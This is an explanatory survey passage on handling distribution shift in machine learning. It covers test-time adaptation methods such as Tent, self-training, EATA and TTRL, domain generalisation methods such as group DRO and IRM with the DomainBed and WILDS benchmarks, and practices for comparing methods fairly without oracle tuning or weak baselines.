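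Some networks gain nothing from new statistics. In *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning*, Rusak, Schneider and colleagues (2021) compared two networks with the same architecture on ImageNet-C, which applies the same corruptions to a much larger set of photographs. Researchers usually report results on it as a corruption error, an average error rate relative to that of AlexNet, an older network. New statistics lowered the corruption error from 66.6% to 56.8% for the network trained only on ImageNet, but it went from 51.7% to 51.8% for the one that had also learned from 3.5 billion loosely labelled images.

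### Minimising prediction entropy

Wang and colleagues' own method, Tent, also recomputes the statistics and then adjusts $\gamma$ and $\beta$ to make the network more confident. It measures confidence by the entropy of the predicted class probabilities,

$$H = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c,$$

which is zero when one class has all the probability. A 60–40 prediction between two classes has entropy 0.67 and a 90–10 prediction has 0.33. Wang and colleagues chose this quantity because predictions with lower entropy were more often correct in their data, and because heavier corruption raised it.

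1. Discard the source values of $\mu$ and $\sigma$. Fix all the learned parameters except $\gamma$ and $\beta$, which make up less than 1% of the network.
2. Take a batch of test images, normalise it with its own statistics and output the predictions.
3. Compute the average entropy of those predictions and how it would change with each $\gamma$ and $\beta$.
4. Move $\gamma$ and $\beta$ a small step in the direction that lowers the entropy.
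5. Repeat with the next batch, starting from the changed network.

In this online version, a parameter update only affects later batches. The offline version adapts to the whole test set before predicting. On ImageNet-C, Tent had an error of 44.0% online and 42.3% offline, so anyone reporting a score should state which version produced it. A service that must answer each batch as it arrives cannot reach the offline figure.

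Tent can correct mistakes by lowering entropy because it uses the same $\gamma$ and $\beta$ for every image in the batch. With a single image, the easiest way to lower the entropy is to give all the probability to whichever class is already ahead, which leaves the answer unchanged. Take a classifier that answers "dog" when an image's score is positive and "cat" when it is negative, with $1/(1+e^{-s})$ as the probability of a dog at score $s$. A shift has lowered all the scores, so that three dogs now score 1.5, 0.5 and −0.5 and three cats score −4.5, −5.5 and −6.5. The third dog is therefore misclassified as a cat. If the only adjustable parameter is a constant added to every score, raising it lowers the average entropy until the constant reaches +2.5. The dogs then score 4, 3 and 2 and the cats −2, −3 and −4, so the boundary lies in the gap between the two groups and all six images are classified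 correctly.

If the shift had lowered every score by one more point, the classifier would have called two of the three dogs cats before any update. Lowering the constant would then keep reducing the entropy until the classifier called all six animals cats. So the same rule that corrects a moderate shift adds errors when the shift is larger.

Tent reduced error in one of Wang and colleagues' experiments and increased it in another. A network trained on photographed house numbers had an error of 18.2% on handwritten digits, and Tent reduced this to 10.0% in one pass. A network trained on handwritten digits had an error of 71.3% on house numbers, and Tent raised this to 79.8%. A method that trained jointly on labelled source images and unlabelled target images reached an error of 38.7% on the same task, so the target images contained usable information.

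At the highest severity on CIFAR-10-C, Tent reduced error from the unadapted network's 40.8% to 14.3%. New statistics accounted for 23.5 points of that improvement, and entropy minimisation for the other three. Entropy minimisation contributed more on ImageNet-C, where new statistics alone gave an error of 49.9%.

### Self-training on pseudo-labels

Self-training uses the network's own predictions as labels. In the version Rusak and colleagues describe, a copy of the network called the teacher labels each test image with its most probable class. A second copy, the student, trains on these pseudo-labels and then replaces the teacher, and the cycle repeats. The teacher can also supply its full set of class probabilities as a soft label. Entropy minimisation is the special case in which the soft labels come from the student and change with every step.

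Many pseudo-labels are wrong, and the usual training loss, $-\ln p$, reacts strongly to a label to which the student gives a low probability $p$. Developers often discard pseudo-labels below some confidence threshold, but this also discards data. Rusak and colleagues instead use the loss

$$\ell = \frac{1-p^{\,q}}{q}, \qquad 0 < q \leq 1,$$

which limits the influence of any one label. If the student gives a pseudo-label a probability of 1%, the usual loss is 4.6 and this one, with $q=0.5$, is 1.8. They chose the settings on four types of corruption that are absent from the main ImageNet-C test, which avoids oracle selection. On those four types, a standard ResNet-50 had a corruption error of 69.5% unadapted, 53.8% with ordinary pseudo-labels, 51.9% after discarding labels below 50% confidence, and 49.7% with the robust loss and no threshold.

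On the main test, the same network had a corruption error of 76.7% unadapted and 62.2% with new normalisation statistics. Tent lowered this to 53.5% and robust pseudo-labels to 50.5%. New statistics did not help the network trained on 3.5 billion images, but updating its other parameters on the test inputs reduced its error from 51.7% to 40.9%.

Results on ImageNet-A show how much self-training depends on the network's initial accuracy. The dataset consists of photographs chosen because an ordinary ResNet-50 misclassifies them. Self-training a ResNet-50 on its own predictions, which were all wrong at the start, raised its accuracy from 0% to 0.13%, about the level of random guessing. On the same photographs, self-training reduced a much stronger network's error from 16.5% to 14.8%.

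### Re-evaluations from 2025 and 2026

Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026), in *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, repeated the comparison on all 75 combinations of corruption and severity in CIFAR-10-C, with a fresh copy of the network for each. Using new normalisation statistics improved accuracy by 12.2 points on average, and Tent improved it by 13.3. They also tested EATA, a variant of Tent that skips uncertain or repetitive predictions and limits how far the parameters can drift. EATA improved accuracy by 12.3 points and differed from using new normalisation statistics alone by only 0.09 points on average.

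Adaptation helped much more when the shift was severe. At the lowest severity, Tent raised accuracy from 86.9% to 90.9%, and at the highest from 56.5% to 81.4%. Each method made the network worse in six or seven of the 75 combinations, mostly mild changes in brightness, fog or contrast, where the unadapted network was already at least 90% accurate. An operator who doesn't know whether a shift has occurred therefore takes a small risk by adapting.

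Their EATA test also used 4,000 clean images from the CIFAR-10 test set to decide which parameters should not drift. The benchmark consists of corrupted versions of that test set, so the method had access to clean versions of some of the scored images. This is easy to overlook and probably made little difference, given how closely EATA's results matched those of plain normalisation, but a data-access statement should mention it.

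The evidence is less favourable for vision-language models, which classify a picture by comparing it with captions such as "a photo of a cat". *The Illusion of Progress?* (Sheng, Liang and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 adaptation methods on 15 datasets under uniform conditions. Eight adapt to one picture at a time. The earliest of these, TPT, makes 63 altered copies of the picture, keeps those the model classifies confidently, and adjusts the caption's numerical representation to lower the entropy of their average prediction. Because these eight methods use no other test pictures, their scores also apply to a system that receives pictures one by one.

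On ten specialised datasets, covering subjects such as flowers, aircraft and satellite images, the model CLIP averaged 55.8% accuracy. TPT raised this to 57.8%, and none of the six later single-picture methods in the same comparison exceeded 57.4%. The best method that accumulates information from earlier pictures reached 59.4%. With SigLIP, a related model, TPT gained 0.2 points on the specialised datasets and the same six methods all lost accuracy, though some of them gained three or four points on datasets related to ImageNet. Sheng and colleagues also found that gains in accuracy often came with a loss of trustworthiness, measured by the reliability of the model's confidence, its resistance to manipulated inputs and its ability to recognise unfamiliar ones.

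### Small, single-class and mixed batches

Batch-normalisation adaptation assumes that the batch represents the target. In a small batch, the mean and standard deviation depend too much on which images happen to be in it. The error in the estimated mean is typically $\sigma/\sqrt{B}$ for $B$ independent values, or half a standard deviation with four values and 7% of one with 200. With a single value, the mean equals that value and the result is always zero. (Most image networks have one value per position in the picture, so a single image supplies many values, but its average level in the channel still disappears.)

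A batch from a single class causes errors, however large the batch is. In the camera example, images of the second class have values around 6. Suppose a batch contains only that class, with values 5.8, 5.8, 6.2 and 6.2. The mean is 6 and the standard deviation is 0.2, so the normalised values are −1, −1, +1 and +1, and the network assigns half the batch to the wrong class. The adaptation has removed the difference between the classes and magnified the small variation within one of them.

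Mixing two kinds of input has a similar effect. Suppose two images come from the old camera, with the values 8 and 12, and two from the new one, with 4 and 6. The batch's mean of 7.5 and standard deviation of about 3 match neither camera's. The old camera's first-class image now gets +0.2 and the new camera's second-class image gets −0.5. Both signs are wrong, whereas the unadapted network would have made only one mistake.

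Entropy minimisation adds a lasting version of the problem, because its parameter changes carry over to the next batch. In a batch that contains only the three dogs from the earlier example, there are no cats to stop the constant at +2.5. After enough such batches, it passes +6.5 and every cat becomes a dog. An operator can cause this by accident, for example by processing a folder of pictures sorted by type. (An attacker who controls some of the inputs can cause it on purpose, as a later section explains.)

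How serious the danger is in practice depends on the data stream. Guha Majumdar and Saha tested batches of 32, 128 and 512 images on six types of corruption. Accuracy rose with batch size for new statistics and for EATA, but not consistently for Tent. They also ran 256 batches in a row without resetting the network and saw no collapse. However, each of those batches contained only one type of corruption, and the experiments varied batch size but not the mix of classes.

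One remedy is SAR, which ignores unreliable predictions and restores the network when it detects a collapse. Its inventors recommend it for networks that normalise each image using only its own statistics, not those of the batch. But these networks can benefit less from adaptation. In Rusak and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10-C, self-training reduced the error of one such network only from 18.6% to 18.0%, while a version with batch normalisation reached 13.1%.

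A batch can also contain images that belong to none of the known classes. Li and Shelhamer (2026), in *A Closer Look at In-Distribution vs. Out-of-Distribution Accuracy*, built batches of 200 images in which half were corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures and half were corrupted house numbers, which the network should reject. Tent raised accuracy on the known classes from 81.7% to 85.3%, but the probability that the network was more confident about a random known image than about a random house number fell from 78% to 70%. When every prediction becomes more confident, low confidence is a less useful warning that an image is unknown. A method called UniEnt, which lowers the entropy of apparently known images and raises that of apparently unknown ones, kept most of the gain in accuracy (84.6%) and raised the probability to 87%. UniEnt would still rank below Tent if only accuracy on the known classes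 were reported.

### Test-time reinforcement learning for language models

Reinforcement learning trains a language model by sampling answers, scoring them and making the high-scoring answers more likely. For mathematics, the score normally comes from comparing the final answer with a known solution. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, removed the known solution and used agreement among the model's own answers, which makes the method a relative of self-training. Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) proceeds as follows:

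1. Sample 64 answers to a test question.
2. Extract the final result from each answer and take the most common one as the label.
3. Give an answer a reward of 1 if its result matches the label and 0 otherwise.
4. Select 32 of the answers for training, and compare the reward of each with the group's average. Make answers with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.
5. Do the same for the other test questions, then return to the first with the updated model and take a new vote. On AIME 2024, a small set of difficult competition problems, the training ran for 80 rounds.

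After this training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B was correct on 40.2% of its attempts at AIME 2024, up from 12.9%. On two other sets of competition problems, it improved from 35.6% to 68.1% (AMC) and from 46.7% to 83.4% (MATH-500). On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it fell from 29.1% to 27.7%. These are level 3 results because the model had trained on the whole set of questions used to evaluate it, so the 40.2% doesn't measure how well a frozen model would do on next year's problems.

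Zuo and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on each benchmark and scored it on the others. They report substantial improvements throughout and conclude that the gains do not rely on overfitting to the adaptation questions. This is better evidence for a frozen model, because the model had not trained on the questions it was scored on. But a model could also improve on several benchmarks by learning something simple that raises scores on all of them. A smaller model in the same study initially scored 25.9% on the easiest MATH-500 problems, below its 36.3% on problems of medium difficulty. Its answers to the easy problems averaged 2,339 tokens (a token is roughly a short word), and the limit was 3,072. After training, its answers to those problems averaged 624 tokens and it scored 71.2%. Part of the gain may therefore come from learning to finish an answer and state it clearly. Adapting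 on half of a benchmark and scoring the other half would be a more direct check, which a later section on audits covers.

The choice of settings matters too. Zuo and colleagues show how bad settings caused runs to fail on AIME 2024, the benchmark with the most striking result. Entropy stayed high in the failed runs, which a developer can detect without labels. But if a developer chose between runs by their AIME scores, the result would be level 4.

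### How agreement can replace labels

Zuo and colleagues also trained the model on MATH-500 with the true answers as labels. This amounts to training on the test, so they used the result as an upper limit. TTRL's accuracy came close to this limit during training, which seems surprising for a method that has no answers to learn from.

If a model answers a question correctly 30% of the time and its other answers are spread evenly over ten wrong results, then about 19 of 64 answers will be correct and each wrong result will appear four or five times. The majority label is almost certainly right, and when it is, every answer gets the same reward that a true label would have given it, so the two kinds of training are the same on such questions. The right answer has to be the model's most common one, but it doesn't have to make up more than half of the answers.

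Zuo and colleagues found that a smaller model's average accuracy on AMC ended more than 20 points above the accuracy of the initial majority vote. This could not happen if training only moved the model's answers to each question towards the initial majority answer. The likely reason is that training on questions with correct labels improves the model's answers to related questions, some of which then gain a correct majority in a later round.

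They offer a further explanation, which they call a "lucky hit". A wrong label still gives the correct reward of 0 to every wrong answer that differs from it. Early in training on AIME 2024, the majority label was right for only 37% of the questions, but 92% of the rewards were correct because the wrong answers were so scattered. The training signal is therefore less noisy than the label accuracy suggests. But when a question's label is wrong, these correct rewards can't by themselves teach the model the right answer. If two of ten answers match a wrong label, one is correct and seven are other mistakes, then seven of the ten rewards are correct, but only the two answers that match the wrong label score above the group's average. The improvement therefore has to come mainly from the questions with correct labels.

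In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested how much TTRL relies on a model's existing ability. They measured the fit between a model and a task by how often at least one of several sampled answers is correct. They applied TTRL for 30 steps to Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose model. On MATH500, where the fit was good, accuracy rose from 40.8% to 62.1%. On SynLogic, a collection of logic puzzles where the fit was poor, it rose from 1.5% to 1.8%. The accuracy of a vote among 16 answers also rose more on MATH500, from 54.2% to 70.5%, than on SynLogic, from 2.2% to 5.2%.

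The puzzles were within the model's ability. In a separate experiment, Wu and colleagues used several kinds of reward to train the model on mathematics problems and puzzles that were not among the test questions. The table gives the resulting accuracy in per cent. "Operation" is a set of questions about invented mathematical operations, and BBH is a mixed set of reasoning tasks.

| Test | Before training | Majority vote | True labels | Random rewards |
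|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 40.8 | 69.4 | 71.0 | 57.5 |
| Operation | 27.2 | 56.4 | 82.4 | 53.6 |
| SynLogic | 1.5 | 2.8 | 42.6 | 10.2 |
| BBH | 45.2 | 33.6 | 62.7 | 32.7 |

Majority voting nearly matched true labels on MATH500 but was far behind on the other three. Random rewards contain no information about which answers are right, yet they produced more than half of majority voting's gain on MATH500 and almost all of it on Operation. A large improvement after label-free training is therefore weak evidence that the model learned from the content of the questions. The training may mostly have made an existing ability easier to use.

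Another possibility is that the model had seen the questions before. Given the first 60% of a MATH500 question, Qwen2.5-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 21% of cases. Wu and colleagues accept that this may reflect leaked test data, but they found no such sign for Operation, where TTRL still raised accuracy from 27.2% to 55.6%. The gains therefore do not require leakage. However, a data-access statement covering only the adaptation stage could miss earlier exposure to the same questions.

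The table also suggests that much of the benefit is available at level 2, with a separate adaptation set, which would leave a held-out set for an honest score. Majority voting on separate problems took the model to 69.4% on MATH500, compared with 62.1% after 30 steps on the test questions. The training data and conditions differed, so the comparison does not rank the two approaches.

### When a wrong majority entrenches an error

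Now suppose that the model gives the correct answer 30% of the time but makes one particular mistake 40% of the time. The mistake usually wins the vote, and then only the answers that repeat it earn a reward. This makes the mistake more common in the next round, so it wins by a larger margin. Eventually the model almost always gives the wrong answer to a question it used to get right 30% of the time. This is hard to detect without labels, because agreement among the answers also rises when the majority is correct.

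TTRL's majority vote is more likely to pick a wrong answer when a task has few possible answers, because mistakes are more likely to coincide. GPQA is a multiple-choice test with four options, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B's initial score of 29.1% was barely better than guessing, which may explain why TTRL lowered it. The other five models in Zuo and colleagues' main comparison all improved on GPQA, by 1.2 to 4.9 points, so the format alone doesn't make the method fail.

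A model's answers to questions about people's intentions or feelings often share the same misreading. Ong, Ryan and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence*, trained the model Qwen3.5-9B with several label-free rewards and scored it on held-out examples. Rewarding agreement with the majority vote lowered its score from 63.1 to 59.9 on recognising humour and from 44.7 to 41.4 on following a user's preferences, although it gained one to two points on sentiment and intent. Ong and colleagues then replaced the vote with tests of the evidence for each answer, which also used no labels but did not reward an answer simply for being popular. For example, if "nice job" could be praise or sarcasm, the model checks whether the speaker's tone fits the words. With these tests, the humour score rose to 69.5 and the preference score to 75.4.

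TTRL can do harm even when the majority answer is correct, because if a question has several valid answers, it rewards one and penalises the rest. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *MS-TTRL*, measured the share of valid answers that a model finds in a fixed number of attempts. On a task of reconstructing three-dimensional structures, models trained with TTRL sometimes approached perfect accuracy while repeating one dominant answer, and Qwen3-8B found only 9% of the valid answers. Their alternative has the model check each distinct answer against the conditions of the problem and gives larger rewards to rare answers that pass, which raised the share to 57%. On a set of mathematical problems with multiple solutions, a smaller model found 34% of the valid answers after TTRL and 44% with the alternative, both lower than its share before any adaptation.

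## Methods that never see the test inputs, and how to compare them fairly

Reweighting and test-time adaptation both need inputs from the target. Sometimes a developer has none, for example because the customer has not yet bought the scanner. The problem of making a model work on an unseen target is called domain generalisation. A domain is one distribution of data, such as the scans from a single hospital, and the developer usually has labelled data from several. Domain generalisation results are level 1.

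### Broader data and augmentation

The simplest approach is to collect source data from more places and train as usual, by minimising the average loss over all the labelled examples (called empirical risk minimisation, or plain training). This approach relies on the extra data covering the inputs the target will contain. In the earlier example, adding labelled infrared photographs to the source would solve the problem of type C, which no choice of weights could solve.

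Augmentation creates variety artificially. The developer trains on randomly altered copies $t(x)$ of each input and keeps the original label, so the objective becomes

$$\min_h \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}_t\big[\ell(h(t(x_i)),y_i)\big].$$

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) describe augmentation as a way of removing features in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*. If colours change at random in the altered copies of the training images, the model can't rely on colour. This helps if the alterations resemble the differences between source and target and leave the correct label unchanged. For example, hospitals stain tissue samples differently, and random colour changes imitate this. But Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2021) point out in *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* that cropping a photograph of a wheat field can cut out ears of wheat that the label still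 lists. They add that augmentation is much less developed for text and molecules than for photographs.

### Training for the worst case

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) divides the source into groups and minimises the risk on the worst of them:

$$\min_h \; \max_g \; R_g(h).$$

The algorithm gives more weight to groups with larger errors as training proceeds. If the target mixes the same groups in any proportions, its risk is an average of the group risks, so it can't exceed the largest one. This guarantee holds only if the target contains no new groups and the inputs within each group keep the same distribution.

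In the running example, a developer using the worst-group rule chooses the alternative classifier, because its error is 10% on any mixture, while the original's could reach 20%. The developer doesn't need to know the target's mixture to apply this rule. However, the original errs on only 5% of type A, so it would have the lower error if more than two thirds of the target were type A.

A developer without groups can instead minimise the risk on the worst distribution near the source:

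$$\min_h \; \max_{Q:\,D(Q,\,p_S)\,\leq\,\rho} \; R_Q(h),$$

where $D$ measures the distance between distributions and $\rho$ is how far the target may move. The target has to lie within this distance, which the developer must choose without target data.

This objective can be too pessimistic to be useful. One version allows any reweighting of the source that gives no example more than four times its original weight, which is enough to include the target in the running example. The worst reweighting puts as much weight as possible on the classifier's mistakes, so the original classifier's 8% source error becomes 32% and the alternative's 10% becomes 40%. This rule therefore selects the original classifier, even though its error on the actual target is 17% and the alternative's is 10%. The loss used in training is usually smoother than a count of errors, so the trained models can differ from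 those of plain training. Groups reduce the pessimism by restricting the worst case to changes that could plausibly happen.

### Features that work in every source

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for features whose relation to the label is the same in every source domain. It learns a feature map $\phi$ and a single classifier $w$ that is optimal in every domain $e$:

$$\min_{\phi,\,w} \sum_e R_e(w\circ\phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{w'} R_e(w'\circ\phi) \;\text{ for every } e.$$

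Suppose an object's colour indicates the right label in 90% of pictures from one source and 80% from another, while its shape is right 75% of the time in both. Plain training favours colour, which is right 85% of the time on average. In a target where colour is right only 10% of the time, a classifier that relies on it fails badly. IRM would keep shape and reject colour, because no single set of probabilities predicted from colour is optimal for both sources. (This is a case of concept shift, because $p(y\mid x)$ changes along with the colours.) IRM assumes that a relation common to all the sources will also hold in the target. If colour were right 90% of the time in both sources, IRM would not reject it.

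Feature-matching methods add a penalty for differences between the distributions of features in different domains. Domain-adversarial networks (DANN) train a second classifier to predict which domain an input came from, and adjust the features until it fails. CORAL matches the features' means and covariances, and MMD compares their distributions using a kernel, as in kernel mean matching. These methods assume that the features can be made alike without losing information about the label, which is doubtful when the label proportions differ between domains. If half of one hospital's patients are ill and a tenth of another's, any feature that reveals illness will have different distributions in the two hospitals, and the penalty will discourage the model from using it.

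### DomainBed: plain training against its rivals

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed, a set of seven image datasets that each contain several domains, such as photographs and sketches of the same kinds of object. They hid one domain at a time, trained on the others and tested on the hidden one. They compared plain training with eight other methods, gave each 20 random settings, and repeated the study three times with new random choices, which involved training 45,900 networks.

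They also compared three rules for choosing among the 20 settings. The first uses held-out examples from the source domains. The second leaves out each source domain in turn, trains a model on the rest and tests it on the domain left out. The third is oracle selection, which uses labelled examples from the hidden domain. The table shows the average accuracy in per cent for five of the methods.

| Method | Held-out source examples | Held-out source domains | Oracle |
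|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 67.0 | 63.8 | 68.9 |
| Group DRO | 65.5 | 61.8 | 68.4 |
| IRM | 66.0 | 62.9 | 69.2 |
| CORAL | 67.2 | 63.9 | 69.1 |
| MMD | 66.8 | 64.7 | 69.4 |

No method beat plain training by more than one point under any of the rules. Group DRO and IRM trail plain training in the first column mostly because of one dataset, DomainNet, where they scored 33.7% and 35.7% against 41.2% for plain training.

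Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not rule out that the other methods can help. Their result concerns image classification with a fairly large network and good augmentation, and a method might do better on a target that fits its assumption. But a developer would need evidence that the target fits, and on these datasets plain training did as well as any other method.

### WILDS: whether unlabelled target inputs helped

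Unlabelled target inputs might help if level 1 methods struggle because they lack information about the target. Sagawa and colleagues tested this on eight datasets from WILDS, which covers realistic shifts such as new hospitals, countries and camera locations. They added 14.5 million unlabelled examples and kept them separate from the scored test inputs, so the results are level 2. They chose settings using labelled data from validation domains distinct from the target.

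The table compares plain training with the most accurate method that used unlabelled data. Scores are percentages, except for poverty mapping, which uses a correlation. For animal species and toxic comments, the unlabelled data came from other domains because none were available from the target domain.

| Task | Plain training | Best method with unlabelled data |
|---|---|---|
| Tumours in tissue images | 82.0 | 91.4 |
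| Land use from satellites | 34.8 | 37.8 |
| Animal species | 32.2 | 32.1 |
| Poverty mapping | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| Wheat detection | 50.5 | 49.3 |
| Molecular properties | 28.3 | 27.5 |
| Toxic comments | 66.6 | 66.9 |
| Product reviews | 54.2 | 53.9 |

Unlabelled data clearly improved results on only two of the eight tasks, even though the last column shows the best method for each task, chosen after the fact, which favours the unlabelled data. On tumours, the choice of method mattered a lot. The best method, SwAV, first learns from unlabelled images that altered copies of a picture belong together, and then trains on the labels. Noisy Student, a form of self-training that lets each teacher finish training before it produces new pseudo-labels, scored 86.7%. A simpler version that updates the pseudo-labels with every batch scored 67.7%, well below plain training.

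Faulty implementations don't seem to explain the disappointing results, because all but one of the methods beat plain training on an older benchmark of photographs and sketches. The unlabelled images were also informative. When Sagawa and colleagues added the satellite images to plain training with their true labels, accuracy in the worst region rose from 34.8% to 58.7%. Without those labels, the methods achieved little of this gain.

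### Test-time adaptation against the frozen model

Adaptation to the scored inputs has a similarly uneven record. In *On Pitfalls of Test-Time Adaptation*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2023) compared ten adaptation methods under common conditions, using a benchmark they built called TTAB. They report three problems. First, settings are very hard to choose because each batch changes the model that processes the next, so a setting that looks good early in the stream may do damage later. Second, the benefit depends heavily on the pretrained model. Third, no method handled all the common kinds of shift, even when tuned with oracle selection, so poor tuning cannot be the only explanation for the failures.

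A newer comparison found the same unevenness among methods for CLIP, a vision-language model. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) evaluated 23 methods on variants of ImageNet. Without adaptation, CLIP's accuracy averaged 57.2% on four natural shifts, such as drawings and newly collected photographs, and 25.5% on corrupted images. On the natural shifts, 21 methods improved on unadapted CLIP, and the best reached 63.0%. On corrupted images, seven methods did worse than no adaptation. One of these, R-TPT, scored 59.6% on the natural shifts but only 4.5% on corrupted images.

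Correcting for shift also explains only part of the gains on the natural shifts. TPT, the early single-picture method, raised accuracy by 2.7 points on the shifted datasets, but also by 2.1 points on the original ImageNet test. The gap between the two therefore narrowed only from 9.5 points to 8.9. Without the unshifted results, the whole improvement would look like better robustness.

### Oracle selection and its substitutes

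DomainBed shows how oracle selection can mislead. IRM averages 69.2% with oracle selection, and plain training averages 67.0% when tuned on held-out source examples. A researcher who compared these two figures would report a 2.2-point gain for IRM. But IRM trails by 1.0 point when both methods are tuned on source examples, and leads by only 0.3 when both use oracle selection. Even that lead comes from one artificial dataset, Colored MNIST, in which the relation between a digit's colour and its label varies by domain. IRM scored 70.2% on it with oracle selection and 51.8% when tuned on source examples. On the other six datasets, plain training was ahead by almost two points under oracle selection.

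Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a method is incomplete unless it specifies how to choose its settings. Cygert, Sójka and colleagues (2024) applied this idea to seven adaptation methods on five datasets in *Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms*. They tried at least eight settings per method and compared five rules for choosing among them without target labels, as well as selection using 100 labelled test images and full oracle selection. The table shows some of the accuracies (%) on ImageNet-C, where the unadapted network scored 18.0%. AdaContrast combines pseudo-labels with training for consistency between altered copies of an image. MEMO adapts to altered copies of one image and then resets the network.

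| How the settings were chosen | EATA | Tent | AdaContrast | MEMO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on source data | 28.9 | 28.0 | 33.3 | 24.2 |
| Accuracy on another benchmark | 14.6 | 31.1 | 31.8 | 23.9 |
| Lowest entropy | 2.0 | 1.5 | 33.3 | 22.6 |
| Most consistent predictions | 23.4 | 29.8 | 3.9 | 24.4 |
| Densest clusters of features | 19.3 | 28.0 | 31.8 | 23.4 |
| 100 labelled test images | 32.3 | 30.3 | 31.8 | 23.6 |
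| Oracle | 36.0 | 31.4 | 33.3 | 25.0 |

With oracle selection, EATA is the best of the seven methods on this dataset, but when settings are chosen on another benchmark, it is the worst and performs worse than no adaptation. Averaged over all five datasets, EATA ranks second and Tent sixth under oracle selection, but Tent ranks above EATA under four of the five label-free rules. MEMO rises from fourth to first or second under every label-free rule because its settings have little effect on its performance.

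The entropy rule fails for EATA and Tent because both already minimise entropy, so it favours settings under which the network has collapsed. Cygert and colleagues found that a rule unrelated to the method's own objective usually came within a few points of the oracle, but not reliably when they made the test stream longer. With settings chosen on another benchmark, Tent scored 28.7% after ten passes through a set of corrupted images, compared with 60.4% for the oracle.

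With 100 labelled images, the result was usually within one point of the oracle. An accuracy of 30% measured on 100 images has a standard error of about 4.6 points, so a sample this small can't separate two good settings, though it can easily reveal a collapsed network. But using the labels makes the result level 4, and a developer who uses them should score the model on other images.

Tuning can also hide cases in which the developer shouldn't adapt the model at all. On DomainNet-126, which contains pictures in several styles, the unadapted network scored 54.7%, and six of the seven methods scored lower even with oracle selection. *Better Practices for Domain Adaptation* (2023) reports that on Office-Home, another dataset of pictures in several styles, the label-free rules did not select the unadapted model when adaptation reduced performance.

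### Weak baselines, unequal access and pretraining

A new method can look impressive because it is compared with a weak one. In the tumour task from WILDS, plain training reached 70.8% accuracy without augmentation and 82.0% with it. Noisy Student, which used the same augmentation, reached 86.7%, a gain of 4.7 points over plain training with augmentation and 15.9 points over plain training without it. In DomainBed, carefully implemented plain training beat the best published results on four datasets. On one of them, PACS, which contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, it reached 85.7% against 84.5%. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz think that their larger network, stronger augmentation and careful tuning contributed to these results, so the older methods might also have improved with the same changes.

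Weak baselines are common in work on adaptation too. Sheng and colleagues observe that most papers on vision-language models copy baseline scores from earlier publications without reproducing them under the same conditions. Rusak and colleagues note that the AdaContrast paper compared its method with Tent at default settings that had not been tuned for the dataset. A stronger starting point can also reduce the benefit of adaptation. In Sheng and colleagues' tests on specialised datasets, TPT's gain fell from 2.0 points to 0.9 when CLIP used captions already optimised with labelled data.

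Researchers can also mix access levels in a comparison without saying so. DANN and CORAL are level 1 methods in DomainBed, where they match source domains with each other, and level 2 methods in WILDS, where they also use target inputs. Differences within a level also matter. Rusak and colleagues consider it unfair to compare MEMO, which uses one image at a time, with methods that learn from many. Cygert and colleagues note that MEMO and AdaContrast have a subtler advantage because they create altered copies of images with some of the same operations that the benchmark's designers used to corrupt the test images. These methods therefore include some information about the shift without using additional target data.

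Pretraining is the hardest form of access to trace. CLIP's training data consisted of 400 million captioned images from the internet. *Optimal Representations for Covariate Shift* (Ruan, Dubois and Maddison, 2022) used CLIP to set a new record on DomainBed, and argues that the captions help explain CLIP's robustness. A photograph and a sketch of a dog have similar captions, so training to match images with captions gives the two images similar representations. This pretraining benefits users, but it makes a comparison with a network pretrained only on ImageNet hard to interpret. Even if the 400 million images did not include the test sketches, they probably included many similar ones. A later method that starts from CLIP may then appear to generalise to an unknown domain when CLIP's pretraining already covered it.

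### Choosing an approach for a deployment

If target inputs exist before deployment, the developer can collect a separate sample, adapt the model, freeze it and test it on a held-out set. The WILDS results are a reason to compare the adapted model with one trained without adaptation before using it. Labelling part of the sample may be simpler than adapting. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz remark that the easiest way to classify cartoons would be to collect a small labelled set of them.

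Sometimes the inputs become available only after deployment. The developer of a hospital system may not know which scanner each customer will use, and privacy rules may prevent hospitals from sharing images. If the inputs arrive in bulk and the answers can wait, test-time adaptation is a reasonable option. Rusak and colleagues recommend it for systematic shifts of this kind, but consider unadapted models more relevant when very different shifts follow one another unpredictably. A model that has just adapted to one condition may be badly prepared for the next.

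A frozen model has an advantage when inputs need an immediate answer. MEMO can adapt to a single image, but Cygert and colleagues found it about ten times slower than the other methods. An evaluation that feeds in data at a constant speed penalises slow methods. *Revisiting Test Time Adaptation under Online Evaluation* did this and found that SHOT, from 2020, outperformed the newer but slower SAR.

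A law or contract may also require a fixed model. If a certificate covers one tested version, updating the model on each batch produces versions that the certifier never examined. Even recomputing the normalisation statistics creates a new version, though the learned parameters stay the same. The developer can still prepare the model with level 1 methods, or adapt it to a separate target sample before certification. Certifying the updating procedure instead would require evidence about the streams of inputs it might receive, including unusual ones.

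### A procedure for fair comparison

These constraints determine which methods a developer should compare. The comparison itself can then proceed as follows:

1. Write down which target data the deployed system will have and when. Compare only methods that need no more than this, and list results from other access levels separately.
2. Start every method from the same pretrained model, with the same augmentation. If a method requires a different model, report that model's unadapted score as well.
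3. Before looking at any target scores, fix one tuning rule and the number of settings each method may try. Apply the same rule and budget to plain training. Label any oracle result as such and never compare it with a result tuned in another way.
4. Give the adaptation methods the same inputs in the same order and in batches of the same size. Include long streams and streams with few classes if deployment could produce them. *BoTTA* (2025), a benchmark for small devices, criticises most earlier benchmarks for omitting streams with few classes.
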